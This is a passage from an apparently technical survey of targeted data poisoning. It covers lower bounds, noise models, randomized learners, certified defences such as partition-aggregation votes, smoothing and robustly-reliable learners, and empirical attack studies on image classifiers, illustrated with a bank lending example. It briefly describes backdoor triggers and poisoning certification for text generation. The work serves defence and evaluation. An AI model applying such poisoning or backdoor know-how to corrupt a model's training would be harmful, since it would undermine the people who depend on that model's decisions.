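Lower bounds in learning theory usually let the distribution depend on the sample size, so they can suggest more error than a user would see. Without an attacker, the hardest coin for n tosses has a bias within about 1/√n of 1/2. But a real coin's bias is fixed, so the excess error soon disappears as the sample grows. For a coin with bias 0.51, the majority of 1,000 tosses is wrong about 26% of the time, while the majority of 100,000 tosses is practically never wrong.

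Chornomaz and colleagues prove that for every learner there is a single distribution on which the attacker can force an excess of order √(dη) at infinitely many sample sizes. So under poisoning, not every fixed distribution becomes safe once the bank has enough records.

The list of possible biases depends on d and η but not on the sample size n. In the ticket version, each file has one of N + 1 biases, so there are (N + 1)^d combinations, or about 10²⁷ for d = 10 and η = 0.0001. At every large enough sample size, at least one combination is bad for the learner. Because there are only finitely many combinations, at least one must be bad at infinitely many sample sizes.

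The guarantee of error at infinitely many sample sizes cannot be strengthened to all large sample sizes. One counterexample is a learner for a single coin that uses a threshold of 0.48 on the share of ones when n is even and 0.52 when n is odd, against an attacker with η = 0.0038. If p is at most 1/2, the learner correctly predicts 0 at large odd sizes, and the attacker cannot move the share of ones enough to change this. If p is at least 1/2, the learner likewise predicts 1 at large even sizes despite the attacker. So for every coin, the excess is nearly zero at every other large sample size. At p = 0.48, though, the learner errs almost every time at large even sizes. A bank that retrains as records arrive would pass through both even and odd sizes.

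The theorem also assumes that the attacker's share η stays the same as the data grow. This is realistic if she controls a broker that supplies 1% of all files. If she can plant only 100 records in total, more data helps. Going from a million records to 100 million lowers η from 0.0001 to 0.000001, and the lower bound for d = 10 falls from 0.018 to 0.0018. Records from a source the attacker cannot reach therefore protect better against a targeted attack than extra records from the same mixture of sources.

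### An attacker who does not know the target

These lower bounds rely on the attacker knowing the test example, including its label. Suppose instead that she has to finish poisoning before the test coin is tossed, and that the learner uses a fixed threshold of 1/2. She can reverse its prediction only if p is within η of 1/2, so predicting the less likely label adds less than 2η to the error. At η = 0.0038, the excess error is at most 0.0076, compared with 0.5 when she knows the label.

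The learner's prediction is equally easy to flip in both cases. But when p is near 1/2, either prediction is wrong about half the time, so flipping it gains the attacker almost nothing unless she knows how the test toss will land.

Randomization still helps a little. If the observed share of ones, s, is within η of 1/2, the learner can predict 1 with probability (s − 1/2 + η)/(2η), which rises from 0 to 1 over that range. By direct calculation, the excess is then at most η for a large sample, half the maximum with the fixed threshold.

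Untargeted attacks typically achieve a gain of this size, and researchers have studied them since 1985 under the name "noise". In their models, the clean labels exactly follow some rule in H, and the learner's error is the probability that its prediction differs from that rule's label on a fresh input.

- In malicious noise, chance picks the records. Each one independently falls to the attacker with probability η, and she can replace it with anything.
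- In nasty noise, the attacker sees the whole clean sample and picks which records to replace. The number she may replace is random, with an average of ηn.
- In nasty classification noise, she also picks the records but can change only their labels.

Under Diochnos's distinction, nasty noise is close to poisoning because the attacker chooses which examples to corrupt. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) points out that learning under nasty noise is at least as hard as learning under malicious noise at the same rate.

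Cesa-Bianchi, Dichterman and colleagues (1999), in *Sample-efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise*, showed that learners with random hypotheses can tolerate more malicious noise than those with fixed ones. To reach error ε, a learner with fixed hypotheses needs a noise rate below ε/(1 + ε). With random hypotheses the limit is 2ε/(1 + 2ε), nearly twice as high when ε is small. Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002) introduced nasty noise in *PAC learning with nasty noise*. They proved that no algorithm with fixed hypotheses can get below an error of 2η, and that any class of finite VC dimension can be learned to an error just above 2η. For random hypotheses they proved only a lower bound of η.

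Blanc found the optimal errors for random hypotheses in all of these models.

| Noise model | Best fixed hypothesis | Best random hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | η/(1 − η) | half of that |
| Nasty, input distribution unknown | 2η | 3η/2 |
| Nasty, input distribution known | 2η | η |
| Nasty classification | 2η | η |

Each entry is the error that a learner can approach with enough data when η is small. No entry depends on d, although the number of examples needed does.

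According to Blanc, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues had already reached the optimal error for malicious noise, but only with a sample larger than the set of possible inputs; with a sample of reasonable size, they reached 6/7 of the error of fixed hypotheses. Blanc's learner needs about d/ε² examples to come within ε of the optimum.

### Where the factors come from

The limit of 2η for fixed hypotheses comes from a single common input. Suppose two rules in H differ only on one file, and a fraction 2η of applicants have that file. The attacker flips the labels on half of these applicants' records. The data now look the same whichever rule is true, so a fixed hypothesis must be wrong about all of these applicants under one of the two rules. A hypothesis that tosses a coin for this file is wrong about half of them on average, so its error is η.

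Under malicious noise, the attacker can't choose to overwrite the true records, so she has to counter them with contradictory copies. If the file belongs to a share η/(1 − η) of applicants, its clean records make up a share η of the sample, and she can add an equal number of contradictory copies. This gives the entries in the first row of the table.

Under nasty noise, an attacker can do more damage when the learner does not know how common each file should be. Blanc's construction has two special files, each held by about a fraction η of applicants, and many rare files. The attacker removes nearly all the records of the first special file and leaves a few with the wrong label, so that it looks like one of the rare files. She replaces the removed records with copies of the second special file that carry contradictory labels, until that file's labels look like fair coin tosses. The learner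 cannot tell the first file from the rare ones, so the best it can do is predict the labels it sees, which makes it wrong about everyone with that file. It is also wrong about half of the applicants with the second file, for a total error of η + η/2 = 3η/2.

A learner given the input distribution would detect that a common file had almost vanished. About d/ε⁴ trusted inputs without labels can replace a full description of that distribution. The bank could use the same trusted application files that protect the list of rules against a targeted attacker. At η = 1%, they would lower the best guaranteed error from 1.5% to 1%.

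Blanc also shows that fixed hypotheses are at a disadvantage only when some inputs are common. If no single file has probability above a small number p_max, one can toss each file's coin in advance and keep the results as a fixed rule. This adds error of order √p_max. This result does not protect deterministic learners from targeted poisoning, because the attacker chooses the distribution and can put all its weight on one file, as in the coin game.

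The right amount of randomness depends on the kind of noise. Suppose all records show the same file, and two thirds of them have the label 1. To achieve the optimal error under malicious noise, the learner must predict 1 with probability at least 3/4, in case the attacker planted the zeros. Under nasty classification noise, it must predict 1 with probability at most 2/3, in case the attacker flipped labels to 1. No learner can satisfy both, so the bank would have to know which kind of corruption it faces. Blanc's learner for malicious noise is a reasonable compromise, because its error is at most about 3η/2 in the other models.

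That learner is also fairly practical. It builds a weighted collection of rules from H over about 1/ε rounds. In each round, it calls a routine once to find the rule with the fewest training errors, and uses the result to correct the collection. For each prediction, the learner uses a single rule with probability 3/19, and otherwise draws seven rules from the collection and takes their majority vote. No comparable method is known for targeted poisoning, where the learner for infinite classes scores an exponentially long list.

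### Drawing one rule is no longer optimal

The majority vote of seven rules may lie outside H, and Blanc proves that this is unavoidable. Blanc also proves that a learner that only draws one rule at random from H cannot reach any of the optimal errors for random hypotheses.

The proof for malicious noise uses a class from the clean-label examples, in which each rule approves exactly one file. Suppose there are 100 files and η is 1%. The learner sees every file equally often, always with the label 0. At least one of the 100 rules gets a probability of 1% or less, however the learner spreads its probabilities. Let that rule be the true one, and suppose that no applicants have the file it approves. Then all the records of that file come from the attacker, and they make up exactly the 1% of the data that she controls. With probability at least 99%, the learner draws a rule that wrongly approves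 one of the other 99 files, so its expected error is at least 1%. The optimal error is about 0.5%. When the attacker can change only labels, the same class forces an error of 1.98% on learners that draw a rule from the class, while the optimum is 1%.

Under targeted poisoning with noisy labels, drawing a single rule from H is enough to achieve the optimal order √(dη), up to logarithms. This order omits constant factors, so it would not reflect a factor of two of the kind Blanc studies.

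The two lines of work also measure error differently. Blanc counts disagreements with the original, uncorrupted rule. The excess error under targeted poisoning counts mistakes on labels that may be noisy even without an attack, and subtracts OPT. The choice of measure can determine whether randomness matters. Blanc notes that if predictions are scored against the corrupted labels instead of the original rule, choosing the rule with the fewest training errors already achieves the optimal error of about η when only labels are corrupted.

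The numbers in the two settings are therefore not directly comparable, but the effect of randomness is clear within each. If the attacker does not know the target, a bank that uses a fixed rule has at most about twice the error it could have had with a random one, so at η = 1% its error is at most about 2% instead of 1%. If the attacker knows the target and can corrupt 1% of a million records, and the repayment rate is 1/2, a fixed majority rule is wrong almost every time, while a random threshold is wrong at most about 56% of the time.

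## Checking trained models: certificates and test attacks

Once a bank has trained a model, it may want to check whether an attacker could have changed a particular decision and whether that decision is correct. The error bounds in the previous sections are not enough for either check, because they are averages over samples and applicants. The bank also needs to do the two checks separately, because a bank that rejects everybody makes many wrong decisions that no attacker can change.

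Most certificates guarantee only that up to a certain number of changes to the training data cannot alter the decision, whether or not the decision is right.

### Reading a certificate off a vote

When a bank decides by a majority vote of models trained on disjoint blocks of data, the vote count gives a certificate. Suppose 600 of 700 models approve an applicant and 100 reject her. Each replaced record changes at most one vote, so after 249 replacements, at least 351 models still approve her and at most 349 reject her. A 250th replacement could produce a tie, so the certificate is 249.

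The bank can check this by counting the votes of models trained on the data it received, even if those data already contain poisoned records. If the attacker replaced at most 249 records, the clean data are within 249 replacements of the received data, so models trained on the clean data would also have approved the applicant. Hanneke and colleagues point out that their vote certifies predictions against about ηn changes for all but a small share of test inputs.

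*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) used such certificates for neural networks. Its attacker can insert and delete training images, so the method assigns each image to a block by a hash of its contents. Replacing an image then counts as two changes, because the old image leaves one block and the new one may join another. A vote of 600 to 100 still certifies the prediction against a total of 249 insertions and deletions, but only 124 replacements. The method also fixes the order of the images and the random seed within each block, because the proof requires that the same block always produce the same model.

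The table shows some of their results. The median is the number of changes at which half of all test images are still both correctly classified and certified.

| Training data | What the attacker can do | Blocks | Median certificate | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 60,000 handwritten digits | Insert or delete images | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% |
| MNIST | Insert or delete images | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% |
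| GTSRB, 39,209 traffic signs | Insert or delete images | 50 | 20 | 89.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 small photographs | Insert or delete images | 50 | 9 | 70.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Insert or delete images | 250 | 5 | 55.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Change labels | 50 | 25 | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Change labels | 1,000 | 392 | 89.0% |

A vote among k models can never certify more than k/2 changes. More blocks raise this limit but leave less data for each model. Having less data hardly matters on MNIST. With 3,000 blocks, each network learns from only 20 digits and is right about half the time, but the vote is right 93% of the time. Photographs are harder to learn from small samples, and the median certificate of nine for CIFAR-10 covers replacing four photographs out of 50,000. If the attacker can change only labels, all the models can share features learned from the whole unlabelled collection, because the images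 are trustworthy. Each model then needs few labels, so the certificates in the last row are much larger.

Each of the 3,000 MNIST networks took about 0.27 minutes to train on a single GPU, for a total of 13.5 hours, though the networks can be trained in parallel.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) enlarges the certificates by letting each record contribute to several models in a structured way. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if a correct prediction on some input takes at least m clean examples, no learner trained on n examples can tolerate more than about n/m poisoned ones. If this is true, there may be little more to gain, because a vote among models that use data as efficiently as possible is within a constant factor of the best achievable robustness.

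The same vote count also covers backdoor attacks, in which the attacker both poisons the training data and adds a trigger pattern to the test input. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this holds only if the pattern alone does not fool a model trained on clean data.

These certificates assume the attacker can use her whole budget on a single target. If she wants the same poisoned model to approve several loans, one set of changes must work for all of them. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) gives a certificate for this case. It uses the vote margin of each test point to compute the smallest share of a group that stays correctly classified after K changes in total. The paper applies the method to generated text by treating each token, a word or part of a word, as a separate classification.

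### Looking inside the models

A certificate based on vote counts assumes that changing a single record is enough to reverse a model's vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculate how many label changes are needed to reverse each model's vote. They then find, in polynomial time, the combination of reversed votes that overturns the majority with the fewest label changes.

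Suppose five models approve an applicant and two reject her. An attacker has to flip two of the five approvals to change the decision, so the vote count alone certifies it against only one label change. But if flipping the five models takes 40, 55, 60, 80 and 90 label changes respectively, the attacker needs at least 95, and the certificate rises to 94.

To get these numbers, Mohgaonkar and colleagues use networks so wide that training them is equivalent to a kernel method, which predicts from similarities between inputs. With two labels, written +1 and −1, and strong enough regularization, the prediction at x is the sign of

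$$\sum_i y_i\,Q(x_i,x),$$

where Q measures how similar x is to each training input. Changing a label reverses the sign of one term, so the attacker's best plan is to start with the terms that support the prediction most. If the sum is 9 and its two largest terms are 3 and 2, reversing the 3 leaves 3, and reversing both leaves −1. The prediction therefore withstands one change and no more.

For one type of model on CIFAR-10, this method certified a median of 219 label changes with ten blocks and 173 with 1,000. On MNIST, the medians were 356 with 12 blocks and 82 with 1,200. These medians cover only correctly classified images. This suggests that splitting into many blocks wastes robustness that a strongly regularized model already has. But ten blocks may not be best in general, since Levine and Feizi reached 392 on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 blocks and a different base learner.

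A single model trained on all of CIFAR-10 certified some test images against 1,000 label changes, or 2% of the data. A plain vote count would need at least 2,000 models to certify against that many changes. However, the certificate is exact only for infinitely wide networks. For a network whose narrowest layer has width w, Mohgaonkar and colleagues cite a high-probability bound of order (ln w)/√w on the difference between its output and that of the infinitely wide network. The method covers only label changes.

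Some predictions have almost no robustness to certify. Gupta and colleagues found handwritten digits for which changing one training label flips a linear classifier's prediction.

### Certificates that rely on random draws

In bagging, the bank trains each model on a fresh random draw of records, so the same record can appear in several draws. The certificate concerns the decision that most of the possible draws would lead to. Let each draw contain k of the n records, drawn with replacement, and suppose a share p of all draws leads to approval. If the attacker replaces r records, a draw misses all of them with probability (1 − r/n)^k, and the model trained on it stays the same. So p can fall by at most

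$$1-\left(1-\frac{r}{n}\right)^{k}.$$

With a million records, k = 1,000 and p = 0.9, approval keeps its majority for up to 510 replacements.

But the bank can only estimate p. If 900 of 1,000 trained models approve, Hoeffding's inequality gives p ≥ 0.841 with 99.9% confidence, and the certificate falls to 417. With 90 approvals from 100 models, it falls to 240. Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. To be 99.9% confident that the certificates of 10,000 such applicants are all correct, the bank would have to lower each one from 417 to 371.

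A vote over 1,000 disjoint blocks of 1,000 records uses the same amount of training data. If the vote is 900 to 100, it certifies the prediction against 399 replacements with no sampling error, so bagging has little advantage here. Levine and Feizi report larger median certificates for their own method than for the bagging method of Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Rosenfeld and colleagues (2020) proposed randomized smoothing against attackers who change training labels. The learner trains many models, flipping each label with a fixed probability before each run, and outputs their most common prediction. The random flips partly hide the attacker's changes. The method certifies that the prediction stays the same if the attacker changes no more than a certain number of labels.

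Smoothing directly would take a great deal of computation. Suppose there are two labels and the learner flips each one with probability 40%. By direct calculation, certifying 100 label changes requires the same prediction in all but about 3 of every 100,000 training runs. To confirm this by sampling with 99.9% confidence, the bank would need about 235,000 runs that all give the same prediction. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid the problem by using linear classifiers, for which they can calculate the result of infinitely many runs. The certificate then has no sampling error and requires no ensemble.

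According to Levine and Feizi, this method certified predictions on CIFAR-10 against a median of 175 label changes. On MNIST, its accuracy without an attack was below 60%, and it could not certify most test images against 200 changes. When distinguishing the digits 1 and 7, it certified fewer than 70% of images against 2,000 changes among 13,007 labels. A specialized version of the block vote certified 95.5% of images against 5,952 changes. Because this attacker can change nearly half the labels but none of the images, that version must rely mostly on the images.

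Differentially private training limits how much any one record can affect the probability of a prediction, and the theorem of Ma and colleagues extends this to several records. Suppose a bank's ε-private learner approves an applicant with probability 0.99. If an attacker replaces k training records, the probability of rejection is at most 0.01·e^(kε), so approval remains more likely as long as k is below about 3.9/ε, which allows three replaced records at ε = 1 and 391 at ε = 0.01. The bank can certify only this probability, and the one model it deploys may still be among the few that reject the applicant.

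If the bank can't calculate the probability of approval, it has to estimate that probability by repeating the full training with fresh seeds. Private training of neural networks also usually gives a weaker guarantee, which allows a small probability of failure that grows with the number of replaced records.

### Certifying that the decision is right

In *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022) certify correctness, assuming that some rule in H is right about every clean example and that the attacker has corrupted no more than a stated share of the data. For each applicant, their learner compares the rules that approve her with those that reject her.

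Suppose among 10,000 loans, the best rule that approves the applicant disagrees with 40 records and the best rule that rejects the applicant disagrees with 290. The true rule disagrees only with corrupted records. If at most 289 records are corrupted, no rule that rejects the applicant can be the true one, so the applicant will repay. If both kinds of rule did equally well, the learner would abstain. An attacker within the budget cannot cause a wrong certified answer, although she can make the learner abstain on her target.

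No learner can certify more than this one under the same assumptions. Suppose some rule disagrees with the true rule about the applicant and about at most a fraction 2η of the clean records. The attacker can make both rules equally plausible by relabelling half of the records on which they disagree, as in the earlier argument about untargeted attacks.

For linear rules and inputs spread evenly over a ball, the share of inputs without a certificate is at most

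$$\pi\sqrt d\,(2\eta+\varepsilon),$$

where ε allows for sampling error. At η = 1%, ε = 0.1% and d = 9, the learner certifies more than 80% of inputs. This is a calculation for an idealized population, not an experiment.

A lender would have trouble assuming that H contains a perfect rule. If 10% of borrowers default unpredictably, every rule disagrees with about 1,000 of the 10,000 records, so the lender cannot claim both that H contains a perfect rule and that only 100 records are corrupt. Balcan and colleagues have a version for noisy labels, but its certified answer for an applicant can be wrong if every low-error rule in H is also wrong about her.

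The method is also slow, because it requires two full training runs for every applicant. To find the best approving rule, the learner adds more than 10,000 copies of the applicant's file to the data, all labelled as repaid, which forces the training routine to approve her. It then repeats the process with the opposite label to find the best rejecting rule.

The certificates also become vacuous when the class is flexible. If H contains two rules that both fit the data perfectly but disagree about an applicant, the learner has to abstain. Large neural networks can usually fit either label. *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners* (Blum and Saless, 2026) addresses this by taking into account how complicated each rule is. Blum and Saless first posted it in 2024 as *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks*.

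For a given number b of poisoned records, the learner outputs a label and two levels of complexity. The label is correct if the true rule is less complex than the upper level and the attacker added at most b records. The lower level is the complexity of a rule that gives this label with at most b training errors. In one example, complexity is the number of times the label switches as a single measurement increases. With no poisoned records, the predicted label is correct if the true rule switches fewer than nine times. With two poisoned records, the guarantee requires fewer than five switches, and with five it requires fewer than two. With six, the data no longer support one label over the other.

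The user still has to judge how complicated the truth might be. The data cannot determine this, but making that judgement is easier than claiming that a particular class contains a perfect rule.

For this measure of complexity, Blum and Saless also avoid retraining. Before any applicant arrives, they process the sorted data from both ends and store the simplest rule for each position and each number of errors. If b is 100, a new applicant then requires checking only the 101 ways to divide the errors between the records below her and those above her. They prove that if the true rule switches c times and the switches are not too close together, about (b + 1)c/ε clean examples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to certify all but a share ε of inputs. At a fixed poisoning budget η, the uncertified share is therefore of order ηc, much like the ηd in the clean-label bounds.

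Another of their measures treats a rule as more complex the closer its boundary lies to the applicant. A rule that approves her with at most b errors must classify at least one of the b + 1 nearest defaulters correctly, so its boundary cannot be farther away than the farthest of them. The learner only has to compare the distance to the (b + 1)th nearest defaulter with the distance to the (b + 1)th nearest borrower who repaid. If complexity instead depends on the margin around all the data, the problem is tractable for two labels but NP-hard for three or more. Blum and Saless acknowledge that such guarantees can take a great deal of computation in general.

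### What attacks have achieved

Gao and colleagues tested several ordinary learners on MNIST in 2021, using 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. For nearest neighbours, they could calculate the effect of the best attack exactly. If 400 of an image's 501 nearest neighbours have the right label and 101 have the same wrong one, the margin is 299, and the attacker must replace half that many images, rounded up to 150, to change the prediction. With many neighbours, accuracy stayed at around 80% when the attacker could replace 100 images for each target. Using more neighbours made the method more robust but slightly less accurate without an attack.

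Gao and colleagues had no exact method for logistic regression or for the three neural networks they tried, so they used a simple attack that added mislabelled copies of the target. The networks were more accurate on clean data but less robust. Dropout and L2 regularization, two standard ways to limit overfitting, improved a network's accuracy without an attack but reduced it under attack. Gao and colleagues suggest one possible explanation, that a model that fits its training data closely also fits whatever the attacker plants there.

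Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested more recent, subtler attacks in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, first posted in 2025. These attacks make imperceptible changes to 1% of the training images and leave all the labels correct. The researchers targeted 100 CIFAR-10 test images of aeroplanes, tried all nine wrong labels for each, and repeated every attack eight times. An attack succeeded only if the retrained network gave the target image the specific wrong label being tried.

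The attack's success rate averaged 79% but varied widely across the 900 combinations of image and label. The attack succeeded every time for 59% of the combinations and less than 40% of the time for 17%.

To find out which images were vulnerable, Xu and colleagues trained 100 networks on clean data and scored each test image by how often the networks classified it correctly during training. They then attacked the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring images in each of the ten classes, for a total of 72,000 runs. Among aeroplanes, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on high-scoring images and 94% on low-scoring ones. For dogs, reducing the attacker's budget from 1% to 0.1%, or 50 images, lowered the success rate from 96% to 26% on high-scoring images and from 99% to 66% on low-scoring ones.

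Comparing extremes makes the score look more useful than it is for ordinary targets. Across 200 random images, its correlation with the main attack's success rate was only −0.14, which explains about 2% of the variation, though for a second attack it was −0.51. Some of the easy targets may also have needed no attack. In 1,135 of 9,000 combinations, networks trained on clean data already gave the wrong label the attacker wanted. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the pattern partly reversed. For one wrong label, the main attack succeeded on 66% of high-scoring images and only 25% of low-scoring ones. Xu and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, because each class has only 500 training images.

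They recommend that people evaluating an attack report its success on the hardest targets, and that defenders protect the easiest targets first. An average over random targets serves neither purpose well, but the bank still needs that average to estimate its adversarial loss.

### A procedure for testing

A bank that wants to test its own learner could proceed as follows.

1. Pick a random sample of applicants with known outcomes to estimate the average error. Separately, pick applicants on whom models trained on clean data often disagree, since these are likely to be more vulnerable. A model's final confidence is a poor guide. In one comparison by Xu and colleagues, networks were more than 99.9% confident about a group of images on which the attack then succeeded 90% of the time.
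2. Fix the budget as a number of records, and state whether the attacker can change files, labels or both, and what she knows about the learner. Repeat the test at smaller and larger budgets, because a single budget may make every target look safe or every target look vulnerable.
3. Prepare a poisoned data set for each target and retrain on it with many random seeds. If the bank plans to keep its seed private, it should draw the seeds after the poisoning. Train on the clean data with the same seeds, so that ordinary mistakes do not count as successful attacks.
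4. For each target, report the share of runs that end in a wrong decision, with a confidence interval. For the average, treat each target as one observation, because runs on the same target tend to succeed or fail together.
5. Retest the worst targets with new seeds. If an attack really succeeds half the time on each of 100 targets, there is still a 32% chance that at least one target shows eight successes in eight runs.

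Eight runs give only a rough estimate of an attack's success rate against a single target. If the attack fails in all eight, the 95% confidence interval still extends to 37%, compared with 3.6% if it fails in all of 100 runs.

Those intervals describe only the attack that the bank tried. Gao and colleagues note that for general learners, no efficient attack is provably optimal, so a stronger one may exist. Xu and colleagues tested two attacks on a network called VGG-13, using images of medium difficulty. With the same budget and the same wrong label, one attack succeeded in 3% of runs and the other in 97%. A tester who had only the weaker attack might have concluded that the network was safe. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* adds that success rates depend heavily on the test setup and that attackers may adapt to a defence.

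A successful attack proves that the number of changes it used is enough. If a deterministic learner has a certificate of 249 for some applicant and the best known attack on her takes 900 changes, the smallest number that works is between 250 and 900.

None of the experiments described here tested the exponential-mechanism learner of Chornomaz and colleagues. For a finite class, a bank could test it without retraining, because the weights give the exact probability of each decision. Take the earlier example with 1,000 rules, a million records and t = 263, and suppose the learner approves a creditworthy applicant with probability 90%. The odds argument shows that 100 replacements cannot lower this probability below 89.5%, and that approval remains more likely than rejection with up to 4,177 replacements. A crude attack that swaps 100 random records for mislabelled copies of her file would lower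 the probability to about 89.8%. The best attack with 100 records would therefore lower her chance of approval to between 89.5% and about 89.8%.
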